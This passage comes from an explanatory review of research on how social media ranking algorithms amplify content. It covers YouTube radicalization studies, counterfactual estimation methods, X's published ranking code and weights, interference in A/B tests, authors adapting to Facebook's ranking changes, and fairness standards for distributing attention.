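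The counterfactual bots come closer to such a group because they copied people who already watched a lot of far-right videos. But the dispute is about moderate viewers who are moving toward extremism, and the researchers did not select any histories on the basis of that change.

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later to find people whose views were changing. They asked whether respondents would support groups that broke the law or used violence for a cause the respondents shared. Among those with enough recorded YouTube viewing, 52 had become considerably more extreme and 286 had changed little. The videos watched by the 52 contained 7% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than those watched by the 286.

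Over the year, however, anger in this group's viewing fell by 31% and grievance by 20%, the opposite of what a rabbit hole would produce. Still, the study is weak evidence for or against a rabbit hole. Its statistical tests treat thousands of videos from the histories of 52 people as independent, the kind of error that Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated with TikTok view counts. The data also don't include recommendations, so they can't show how people found the videos.

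### Where the choices came from

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier recommendations may have shaped viewers' choices, even if those choices now explain most extreme viewing. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in their 2020 data as a subscriber who chose to watch it. Their rabbit-hole count would exclude her, and her resentment, as measured by the survey in late 2018, might already reflect the effect of that recommendation. Past ranking can have a similar hidden effect on a chronological feed, because it may have led people to the accounts they follow.

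The counterfactual bots can't separate recommendations from viewers' choices either, because they start from a watch history that YouTube had already influenced. YouTube's sidebar recommendations may stop reflecting a far-right history after 30 videos, but that history could still influence what the viewer chooses to watch.

The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 are the best evidence against a large hidden effect, because they cover the period when the older system was in use. They show no escalation within sessions and no growth in the far-right audience, although the share of viewing time spent on far-right videos nearly doubled. Ribeiro and colleagues' comment histories, by contrast, show many individuals moving towards the Alt-right in those years. The two findings are compatible, because an audience can gain new members without growing if others leave.

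A new viewer's choices also start from what YouTube shows her first. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, studied this starting point during the French presidential campaign of early 2022. In about 12,000 sessions, bots with no history opened YouTube's national news section, played a random video and let autoplay choose the next four. About 99% of the recommended videos from politicians with a clear left–right position came from the far left or far right.

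Figeac and colleagues call this a structural bias, but they did not measure how much each party posted or how popular its videos were. They acknowledge that the recommendations may have reflected what was available. Established news outlets also received about 80% of the recommendations that the researchers could classify at the first video and 70% by the fifth, far more than politicians and independent creators combined. The bots had no preferences, so this decline shows where autoplay leads someone who never intervenes. A real viewer might well have stopped or chosen something else.

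Although some of these studies are recent, their data on YouTube's own recommendations are several years old. Efstratiou and colleagues point out that new audits have become harder because YouTube's programming interface no longer offers the data that many earlier audits relied on. A long-running experiment on new accounts, like Twitter's, could show whether recommendations shape viewers' tastes, but only YouTube could run it.

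## Estimates from recorded data and published code

Researchers who can't run an experiment may still have a record of what a platform showed users and how those users responded, and sometimes part of the code that chose the posts. They can use these to work out which posts a different system would have shown and to estimate how users would have responded.

A computer can work out which posts an alternative rule would have shown by applying that rule to the candidate posts from each past visit. This replay also requires whatever information the rule uses. For a chronological feed, the computer only has to sort the candidates by time. Milli and colleagues did a small replay when they built a new feed from the roughly 18 tweets they had collected for each person.

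Replay can't show whether a user would have followed an author whose post she never saw. It also holds the recorded candidates and history fixed, although a different system would gradually have changed both.

### Reweighting what happened

Inverse propensity weighting estimates the missing behaviour from visits in which the old system happened to show what the new one would have shown. Visits that are typical of the new system count for more, and visits that are typical of the old one count for less:

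estimated outcome = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (q ÷ p) × outcome

Here n is the number of visits. For each visit, p (the propensity) is the probability that the recorded system would show what it showed, and q is the probability that the alternative system would show the same thing.

In an invented example, a feed has one slot and shows post type T in 80 of 100 visits. The baseline would show T in 20% of visits. The outcome measured is whether the user follows a new account.

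| Shown | Visits | Follows | Weight (q ÷ p) | Weighted follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type T | 80 | 8 | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 2 |
| Something else | 20 | 4 | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | | 18 |

The observed follow rate is 12%, and the estimate for the baseline is 18%. The estimate is higher because the baseline would show T less often, and users followed someone in 20% of the visits without T but only 10% of the visits with it. The estimate is imprecise, since one more follow among the 20 visits without T would have raised it to 22%.

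The probabilities have to be right for each visitor. Suppose the feed showed T mostly to people who rarely follow anyone. The gap between 10% and 20% would then partly reflect who saw the posts rather than the posts themselves. Giving each visitor her own value of p corrects for this, but only if the record includes everything that affected both what the system showed her and how likely she was to follow someone. A platform can log these probabilities as it chooses posts, but outsiders usually have to guess them.

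The method fails when the recorded system never showed what the baseline would show. If the feed had shown T in all 100 visits, with 10 follows, every weight would be 0.2 and the estimate would be 2%. This would count the other 80% of the baseline's visits as producing no follows, although the data contain no information about them. If the feed had shown something else just once, that visit would have a weight of 80, and a single follow would add 80 percentage points to the estimate. Analysts often cap such weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the system already in use. A ranked feed that always shows the highest-scoring posts, with no randomness, has the same problem wherever a chronological feed would have shown something different.

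Whole feeds are harder to estimate than single slots because the weights multiply. Suppose a feed has ten slots, each filled independently with the probabilities in the example. The baseline would produce a feed without any T posts about 11% of the time (0.8^10). The recorded system would produce one about once in ten million visits (0.2^10), and that visit would have a weight of more than a million. Researchers can avoid such large weights by assuming that a user's reaction to a post doesn't depend on the posts around it, and weighting each slot separately. But this assumption excludes some of the effects people worry about, such as a user ignoring one angry post but closing the app after five.

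### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Sometimes an outside event changes what people see for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the event partly substitutes for random assignment.

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), Amit Sharma, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts estimated how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations led to products that people would have visited anyway. They searched nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million Amazon visitors for products whose traffic suddenly surged while direct interest in the products recommended beside them stayed flat.

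Suppose an online shop's page for a tent gets 1,000 visits on a normal day, and 100 visitors click on the sleeping bag recommended there. Many of them may be planning a camping trip and would have searched for a sleeping bag anyway. One day a television programme features the tent. Visits rise to 5,000 and clicks on the recommendation rise to 200, but no more people than usual search for the sleeping bag. The 4,000 extra visits produce 100 extra clicks, a rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the recommendation causes 25 of the 100 clicks on a normal day, and the other 75 visitors would have found the sleeping bag without it.

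Across more than 4,000 products with such surges, Sharma and his co-authors estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. The estimate depends on visitors during a surge being as open to recommendations as the usual visitors, and products that suddenly become popular may not be typical. It also can't be applied to social media, because a shopper can search for a sleeping bag she already has in mind, but hardly anyone searches for a stranger's post without knowing it exists.

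A change to a platform's ranking can also serve as a natural experiment if it leaves some users or posts unaffected. Bagchi and colleagues had no such group when they studied Facebook's emergency changes, so they could only compare time periods. A published rule with a cut-off would provide a comparison group. Antipov (2026) writes in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X's August 2026 code moves some new posts by authors with up to 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. Authors with 990 and 1,010 followers should be similar apart from this boost, so researchers could compare how many views their posts get. They would have to allow for X's own experiments, because some of the settings differ between groups of users.

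### What Twitter and X published

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. It withheld "training data or model weights", according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). Model weights are the numbers a model learns from data, and without them nobody can reproduce its predictions. They differ from the ranking weights, the short list of numbers that turn predicted likes and replies into a score.

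Twitter published its ranking weights, which no major platform had done before, but they were not in the code. Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute that engineers adjust the weights often and store them separately. The company also released the code for training its models and suggested trying it on simulated data. However, it left out even the training code for the classifiers that detect most kinds of rule-breaking, so outsiders could not examine much of how borderline posts are demoted. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* adds that some of the features fed into the models were missing or described only in general terms. According to the company's notes on the code, the release also lacked the top-level files needed to build the whole system.

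X published a newer version of this code in 2025, the one Bekavac and Mayer traced, although Social Media Today reports that X never updated the code. On 20 January 2026, X released the code for a new system based on Grok. Elon Musk had promised to release the code again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

The January release left out the ranking weights, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* pointed out. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and said it could not really be used for an audit. In May, X added a version of the prediction pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end.

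A release on 13 August 2026 made X's public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release included the ranking weights, the filters that limit a post's visibility, and the code X uses to train and run its main model. X also supplied synthetic data and scaled-down settings for people without its computing resources. Some users can now download a monthly summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility.

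Anyone can use the ranking weights to calculate how much one prediction counts against another. In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, sending the post in a private message 5, and copying its link 20. The negative weights were much larger, at −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for reporting the post. The system multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of people who have taken it. X added this explanation the day after some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so by Antipov's figures the predicted report subtracts less than half of what the predicted like adds (468 ÷ 1,000 = 0.47).

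The published code is not enough to calculate which posts X amplifies, because that requires predictions for real users and real posts. A model trained on synthetic data learns how synthetic users behave. Narayanan considers data much more important than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Publishing more code would therefore not solve the problem, and privacy is the obvious reason to withhold the data. Researchers can still combine the published rules with feeds they have collected. Efstratiou and colleagues analysed feeds from February 2023, about a month before X first released the code, and they think it highly likely that the released system or a very similar one produced them.

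The weights also go out of date quickly. In early December 2026, Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, listed the changes since August in a thread titled *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. According to Mick, the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, and the weight for a like had reached 0.708. The penalty grew by 29%, but the weight for a like grew faster, so the penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

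Mick also found that X labels posts written to attract replies and says it gives them no credit for predicted replies. The public code omits the switch that would apply this rule in the final ranking, so he could only infer that it was active. Outsiders can't see what X's servers are running, so the same doubt applies to the whole release. In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the published code matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Researchers can test a few rules themselves. For example, the code removes posts more than 48 hours old, so a ranked feed full of week-old posts would show that the live system doesn't match it.

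### A simulation of misinformation on X

In September 2026, Li and Gao used the 2023 code to study why posts from unreliable sources spread. They suspected that one cause was the weighted sum, in which likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. They call likes and retweets fast reactions because each takes one click, and replies and quotes slow reactions because people have to write something.

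The study used 40 million tweets about the US election from May to November 2024, when a version of the 2023 system was in use. The researchers labelled tweets by the websites they linked to, but this method covered only 2.2% of the total. In this part of the study, which involved no simulation, they compared tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the combined replies, retweets and quotes for tweets linking to unreliable sources, and 46% for tweets linking to established news outlets.

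The tweet data had no record of who had been shown what, or with what probability, so Li and Gao could not use inverse propensity weighting and built a simulator instead.

1. They trained a model with the same general design as Twitter's to predict four reactions to each tweet: replies, retweets, likes and quotes.
2. They combined the predictions using Twitter's published weights. Quotes had no published weight, so they chose 2.
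3. They gave each tweet exposure in proportion to its score, with about 100 showings for a tweet with the median score.
4. They drew random numbers of reactions, adjusted so that the pattern of replies matched the real one.
5. They changed the scoring rule, kept everything else fixed and ran the simulation again.

The most effective new rule was a gate, which multiplies the old score by a number between 0 and 1:

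new score = old score × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s − θ) ÷ c))

Here s is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c controls how gradually the gate opens. A tweet keeps half its score when s equals θ and nearly all of it when s is far above θ. When s is far below θ, the tweet keeps almost none of its score, even if the model predicts many likes.

With a threshold of 2, the share of exposure going to unreliable sources fell by 8.1% and the share going to established outlets rose by 6.4%. Together these figures imply that the unreliable sources' share fell from about 44% to just over 40%. Changing the weights without a gate worked less well. Of the 2,083 combinations Li and Gao tried, about three-quarters helped unreliable sources. Applying X's August 2026 weights for replies and quotes made no significant difference.

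Unreliable sources got less exposure than established outlets even without the gate, which requires replies and quotes. In the real data, their tweets got on average a third of the impressions of tweets linking to established outlets, and in the simulation with the original rule they got 37%. The gate widened this gap, although Li and Gao describe it as narrowing one. The study therefore shows that X gave unreliable sources more exposure than the gate would have, but not that it gave them more than reliable sources. A comparison with a chronological baseline could give a different answer.

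The effect of the suspected mechanism is also limited because the 2023 weights already favoured replies heavily. The average predictions that Li and Gao report for tweets with equal engagement imply that likes and retweets contributed about 14% of the score for unreliable sources and 12% for established outlets.

The simulator matched some real patterns well. It gave unreliable sources 22.1% of the exposure across 18,884 labelled tweets, compared with 20.6% of actual impressions. It underestimated how concentrated exposure was, with the top tenth of tweets getting 82.5% of simulated exposure, compared with 98.1% of real impressions. Even a good match under the old ranking rule is only indirect evidence that the simulator would be accurate under a new one.

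The result depends most on the third step, and on X a post's reach does not necessarily rise in proportion to its score. The simulated model uses 18 features and gives each tweet one score for all users, whereas Twitter's used several thousand and scored each tweet separately for each user. The simulation leaves out negative reactions such as reports. Nothing in it adapts, so authors never learn to ask for replies, as some surely would if replies helped their tweets reach more people. Li and Gao ran 46 variations, which all gave results in the same direction. These variations changed things like the training data and the division between fast and slow reactions, but kept the broader assumptions.

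Li and Gao also say that the gate does not detect misinformation. Among 400 tweets whose claims an AI model rated, the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They also found that 851 tweets with Community Notes, the fact-checks that X's users write, relied less on fast reactions than similar tweets without notes. The best-supported finding is therefore only that tweets linking to unreliable sources attract relatively more retweets and fewer replies. The effect of a gate on X itself is still a prediction, which X could test with an experiment.

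### Researchers' legal access to platform data

Platforms hold the records these methods lack. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers who are studying systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

Researchers at universities or non-profit organisations apply to the platform itself for data that anyone can see on the site, such as posts and view counts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One breach was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting it with their own software.

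Data that are not public follow a slower route, which opened on 29 October 2025.

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, explain why she needs the data and how she will protect them, and commit to publishing her results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve her request, normally within 80 working days. For X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube, that country is Ireland.
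3. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data by a set date.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative.

Under the Commission's rules, researchers can request data such as records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalize recommendations and the results of A/B tests. With the candidate posts from each visit and their scores, researchers could replay alternative rankings on real feeds. To apply inverse propensity weighting, they would also need the probability with which the system chose each post, which a platform can't provide if it never recorded it. Article 40 covers data that platforms hold, so researchers can use it to obtain the results of past experiments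 but not to require new ones.

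## Effects on authors and networks that short experiments miss

Most experiments on ranking change the feeds of only some users, whereas a new law or a redesigned platform would change everyone's. The effect of changing some feeds can differ from the effect of changing all of them because users with different feeds affect one another, which is called interference.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the error as a simple difference:

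bias = effect measured in the test − effect of changing the system for everyone

The second term compares a platform where everyone has the new system with one where everyone has the old. Neither platform exists during a test. Twitter's chronological control group, for example, used a platform where nearly everyone else had a ranked feed.

### Are Twitter's figures underestimates?

Huszár and colleagues expected contact between the two groups to make their feeds more alike, so they concluded that the study's amplification ratios "likely underestimate" the effect of ranking. They offered this as an intuition and did not model how tweets passed between the groups.

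In a hypothetical case, a party's tweets would reach 10% of users if everyone had a chronological feed and 20% if everyone had a ranked one, so the true ratio is 20 ÷ 10 − 1, or 100%. In the experiment, people with ranked feeds retweet the party, and some of their followers in the control group see those retweets, which raises the party's reach in that group to 13%. The measured ratio is then 20 ÷ 13 − 1, or 54%.

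But the study's main finding was a difference between parties, and contamination can make that difference look larger or smaller. Suppose ranking raises a second party's reach from 10% to 18%, a true ratio of 80%. If retweets lift its reach in the control group to 11%, its measured ratio is only 64%. Both parties' measured ratios are too low, yet the second party now appears to gain more from ranking than the first. The right's measured advantage on Twitter could therefore be larger or smaller than the real one.

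Even a single party's ratio could be too high. Someone with a chronological feed might read 50 posts before closing the app. If ranking leads the people she follows to retweet more of everything, those retweets push some politicians' tweets so far down her feed that she doesn't reach them. The control group then sees fewer of these tweets than it would on a wholly chronological platform. The researchers' intuition seems more likely to be right for politicians whose tweets circulate widely than for those whom few people retweet.

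### Tests that exaggerate an effect or reverse it

Facebook clearly overestimated the effect of a change to its job listings when it tested the change by assigning individual users at random, as Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) report in *Network experimentation at scale*. The change moved jobs with few applications up the list. In that test, applications to jobs that previously had none rose by 71.8%. When Facebook assigned whole commuting zones instead, they rose by 49.7%. In the user-level test, people in the treatment group often applied to a job before anyone in the control group did. A later application from the control group then no longer counted as going to a job without applicants, although the person might have sent it anyway.

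Authors compete for readers' attention in much the same way. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024), Zhan, Han and colleagues tested a new system for distributing paid promotion on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. They randomly assigned creators to the old or new system. On one outcome, the usual comparison showed a significant improvement, but a second experiment that kept the groups' viewers and creators apart showed a significant decline.

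Treated videos made up half the videos but got 56% of the showings. Suppose there are 1,000 showings, and viewers like 10% of the videos the old system shows them and 9.5% of those the new one does. The treated videos get 560 showings and about 53 likes, and the others get 440 showings and 44 likes, so the new system seems to raise likes by 21%. If the platform adopted it for everyone, there would still be 1,000 showings, and likes would fall from 100 to 95.

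Ranking systems can also interfere with each other through the data they learn from. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025), one algorithm always shows whatever has done best so far, while another sometimes tries something unproven. On its own, the first can settle permanently on a poor choice, so its losses keep growing in proportion to time. If the two share data, the first learns from the second's trials, while the failed trials count only against the second. The first then performs better in the test, although it would do worse if everyone had it.

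This result comes from a simplified mathematical model. It matters most for comparisons between two ranking systems, because a chronological feed doesn't learn from anyone's clicks.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

**Assigning clusters** puts people who interact with one another in the same group. Facebook tried this with a new design for replying to Stories, which put most emojis behind a button. People with the new design sent 24% fewer emoji replies whether the company assigned individuals or clusters. Karrer and colleagues found that creators received 6.4% fewer emoji replies under cluster assignment, but they detected no change under individual assignment, where each creator heard from viewers in both groups.

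That figure is still much too small. Every reply sent is a reply received, so if all users had the new design, replies received would also fall by about 24%. The clusters captured roughly a quarter of the effect, because only about 40% of the connections between users lay inside them. Larger clusters would contain more connections but leave fewer clusters to compare. Simulations in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) suggest that clusters help most when people's contacts are closely connected to one another and influence one another strongly. Clusters would probably help less on a platform where most posts come from strangers.

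Assigning whole countries to treatment or control separates the groups more, but posts and data still cross borders. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that boosted recently published content in some countries. Among the control countries, engagement with recent content was also higher in those whose tastes overlapped more with the treated countries' tastes. The researchers think the system learned from treated users which new items were appealing, then recommended them elsewhere, but they caution that this is a correlation. Countries also differ in their elections, holidays and news, and there are few countries over which to average out those differences.

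**Separating authors as well as readers** prevents competition between the groups. Each group's readers see only posts by that group's authors, which leaves fewer posts to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this smaller choice at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *The Price of Isolation*. Every group had the same ranking system, so any difference came from the separation. With 10% of viewers in each group, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on new content from unfamiliar creators by 12.3%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and creators, the reduction was 29.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

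One might expect a huge platform to have enough good posts left over. According to their model, that depends on how rare the best matches are. If a few posts suit a reader far better than all the rest, the loss is approximately:

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

Here p is the share of authors who remain, and a lower α means that exceptional matches stand out more. With α = 10, keeping a tenth of authors reduces the value of the best match by about 21%, whether the platform has a million posts or a billion. This reduction affects both groups, so comparing them can still be informative, but the result applies to a smaller platform than the real one.

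Zhan and colleagues instead let the groups compete and corrected the result using a model of how videos get shown. Their corrected estimates were close to those from the separated groups on all three outcomes they checked. The correction is only as accurate as the model, and it doesn't predict what creators would make under the new system.

Keeping a control group for years, as Twitter did, gives readers time to change their habits. But it doesn't show how authors would write without ranking, because they write the same tweets for both groups and have little reason to write for the 1% with a chronological feed. A platform could instead switch everyone back and forth between systems, but the effects of one period would carry over into the next. The periods would also have to be very long if authors need months to adapt.

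Giving the new system to more people in stages can at least reveal a problem. Zheng and Zhao suggest checking whether the estimated effect grows as the share of people with the new system rises. Li and colleagues propose a related warning sign. If sending more users to the apparent winner makes the platform's overall results worse, the test has probably picked the wrong system.

### How authors respond to their audience

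Facebook's cluster experiments provide some of the better evidence that feedback affects posting. In the Stories test, creators got fewer replies, and the number who posted on a given day fell by 0.25%. In the jobs test, employers got more applications and became 17% more likely to post another job (interval about 1% to 33%). Both results concern how much people post rather than what they say.

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that showed no significant benefit in tests before launch. Once it was in use, creators updated their thumbnails to suit it, and later analyses found an improvement. Zheng and Zhao give no figures and note that the ranking system may have added to the improvement by showing the successful items more often.

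The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in participants' own posting after eight weeks with an engagement-based feed. But the experiment changed only what they read, not how many people saw their posts. If authors mainly learn from likes and reach, this kind of experiment would miss the effect. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that audience feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. He bases this on a model of supply and demand, but no experiment here compares that effect with the others.

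### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. They show that the company's measure of success gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. They also show a commercial motive for the change, since comments and other interactions had declined throughout 2017.

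Authors soon noticed the new incentives. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about self-care and animals did poorly. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

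These accounts come from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party whose posts have become hostile may prefer to blame an algorithm. Nobody compared the Polish party's posts with what it would have written otherwise. Still, publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously enough to propose changes. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair objection to blaming ranking for all polarization, but it doesn't address whether these publishers and parties changed their posts.

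Studies of what spread after the change can't settle that question either. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that articles on divisive topics had risen. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US parties, in which shares of Republican posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic posts in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought the ranking change was a possible cause but said it was hard to be sure. In both cases, readers' choices or the new ranking could have produced the result even if no author wrote differently.

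Facebook's earlier ranking changes, made in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour high-quality news, offer a better test, and the results were more encouraging. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) studied how German newspapers responded, using both their Facebook posts and their print editions. Facebook doesn't rank print editions, so comparing the two helps separate responses to the platform from changes in the news. The concentration of political viewpoints within each outlet fell by about half a standard deviation. When authors adapt to a ranking system, the supply of posts can therefore become more varied, depending on what the platform favours.

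Authors can also get around a ranking change. When Facebook made sensational posts about health and politics less visible, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime, according to Stray and colleagues. A short test of the change would have recorded the drop in sensational health and political posts but not the crime stories that came later.

### Ranking and the supply of posts

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, generalizes from such observations. He argues that ranking gives some messages more reach, posters learn which messages spread, and the supply of messages available to everyone gradually changes. He calls ranking by engagement a "selection environment". On this view, experiments can find little short-term persuasion even while ranking seriously damages the information people have to choose from.

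An invented example shows how much an experiment could miss. At first, 10% of posts are hostile. Ranking gives a hostile post 1.4 times the reach of any other, and each month authors adjust so that the ratio of hostile to other posts grows by the same factor:

ratio after t months = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 1.4^t

After five months, 37.4% of new posts are hostile. Hostile posts make up the same share of a chronological feed but 45.6% of the ranked feed, which gives them extra reach. An experiment comparing the two feeds would measure an effect of about 8 percentage points, although the share would have stayed at 10% if nobody had ever had a ranked feed. Real growth would be slower and would eventually stop, because readers tire of hostility and many authors won't write it for any amount of reach.

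The argument is plausible, but null results from short experiments don't support it, because they are equally consistent with ranking having no effect on what authors post. A good test would measure what authors write, including posts that hardly anyone sees, rather than what appears in feeds.

A platform could test Clementson's claim by randomly choosing authors and giving their civil posts extra reach for a year. If he is right, civil posts should come to make up a larger share of what those authors write than of what other authors write. If that didn't happen even though the chosen authors noticed their larger audience, it would count against him. Authors copy one another, so the difference between the two groups would probably understate the effect. The test would also have to track who stops posting, since departures can change the mix of posts even if no author changes style.

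Copying is less of a problem if whole communities are separate. In *Yourfeed*, Epstein and Lin (2022) propose assigning people to several "worlds" on an experimental site, each with a feed that depends only on what its own members do. With ten worlds for each ranking system, researchers could see whether the worlds under one system consistently differ from those under another. Their version of the site can't test the supply argument, because its posts have no authors and pressing "share" doesn't send them to anyone. Testing it would require participants who write for an audience and care whether it grows.

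### Does a platform ever settle?

A new ranking system can have one effect in its first week and another after authors, readers and competing platforms have responded. Stray and colleagues compare this to sales of a new kind of trainer, which jump at first, then fall back as keen buyers get their pair and rivals copy the design.

The long-run effect is well defined only if the platform eventually settles, and Stray and colleagues doubt that it does. Facebook's history supports their doubt. In spring 2020, it stopped ranking civic and health posts higher because they were predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Its researchers had blamed this feature, among others, for rewarding sensational content. By August 2021, it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. A party that had turned negative to suit the 2018 system was then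 posting under a different one. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* adds that such changes often arrive gradually and around major events such as elections, which makes it hard to say when one system ended and the next began.

If authors take six months to adapt and the ranking weights change every three months, nobody will observe the settled effect of any one set of weights. Researchers can still study the combined effect of a platform's changes over several years, but they would need a comparable group of authors and readers who were not exposed to those changes. On a global platform, such a group may not exist.

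## When amplification counts as harm

Showing that ranking has harmed anyone requires a standard for judging feeds, not just a measured difference between two of them. People who agree on the measurements can still disagree about the standard.

Lum and Lazovich distinguish two worries in the debate. The first is that people see overtly harmful content, such as extremist material or misinformation. The second is that some groups get more exposure than others without good reason. Keller's example of the second is a search for professors that returns only pictures of white men. The harm there comes from leaving out everyone else, not from any one picture. Lum and Lazovich suggest calling the two problems "algorithmic exposure" and "algorithmic inequality", since a platform can do well on one and badly on the other.

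### Any exposure to harmful posts

Suppose a terrorist group's recruitment video reaches 10,000 people in the ranked feed and would have reached 12,000 in a chronological one. Its amplification is −17%, but 10,000 people have still seen it. For content like this, Lum and Lazovich would ignore the baseline and count everyone who sees it, including those who follow its author. The argument for this is that if the video harms a viewer, she is harmed whether or not another feed would have shown it to her too.

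The main objection is that somebody has to decide which posts are harmful, and platforms are bad at it. Keller points out that algorithms designed to find terrorist material can't tell propaganda from news reports about it, and that critics blame such software for YouTube's deletion of videos documenting war crimes in Syria. The errors also disproportionately affect some people, including speakers of African American Vernacular English.

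In a hypothetical set of a million posts, 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so the platform demotes 900 harmful posts and 9,990 harmless ones. A count of how often people see harmful posts would show a large improvement but leave out the harmless posts that were demoted.

Keller also doubts that ranking should matter here, because a platform that could reliably recognize illegal posts should delete them instead of ranking them lower. But this assumes that each post is harmful or harmless by itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a case where the harm comes from many acts together. A man is trapped in a tank, and a thousand people each have a button with a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding it. If they all press, the chance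 that he drowns is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, although hardly any single press would have made a difference.

Lazar thinks online radicalization can work like this. Each post has a tiny chance of radicalizing any given reader, but with enough posts and readers, it will probably happen to someone. Banning one author would be out of proportion to what he did. But the platform can reasonably reduce the reach of all such posts, because it combines them into a serious risk. In the tank example, halving the number of presses lowers the chance of drowning to 39%. So demotion is sometimes a better remedy than deletion, though a platform would still have to identify the pattern.

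### A fair share of attention

People who worry about unequal exposure disagree about when it is justified. Lum and Lazovich note that some see no problem as long as amplification matches users' interests, while others want platforms to amplify people whom society has traditionally marginalized.

Lazar offers a more developed theory, which treats the distribution of attention as a question of justice because attention is scarce and platforms distribute it. For speakers, he borrows the principle of fair equality of opportunity, which the philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs and public offices. Under this principle, the size of someone's audience may depend on talent and effort, but not on morally irrelevant traits. For audiences, Lazar gives priority to people in marginalized or oppressed groups, so that their place in society doesn't leave them with worse information or fewer chances to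 organize. He ranks neither principle above the other, so a platform should consider a less equal distribution among speakers if audiences would gain a great deal from it.

One objection is that nobody is entitled to an audience. The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung defend a fair opportunity to speak but say it "is not a right to have others listen". Lazar replies that treating people as equals means giving them at least a first hearing from some suitable audience, though they can forfeit this claim by what they then say. This is a reasonable minimum, but it leaves open how much larger one person's audience may be than another's.

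It is also hard to tell from exposure figures whether groups had equal opportunities, because groups differ in what they post and in how many people want to read it. Lum and Lazovich consider auditing each part of the system for bias, but parts that are fair in isolation can interact to produce an unfair result. They also consider dividing a group's exposure by the size of its receptive audience, but the usual proxy for that audience is the follow graph, which the platform's own recommendations have shaped.

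### Two verdicts on the same figures

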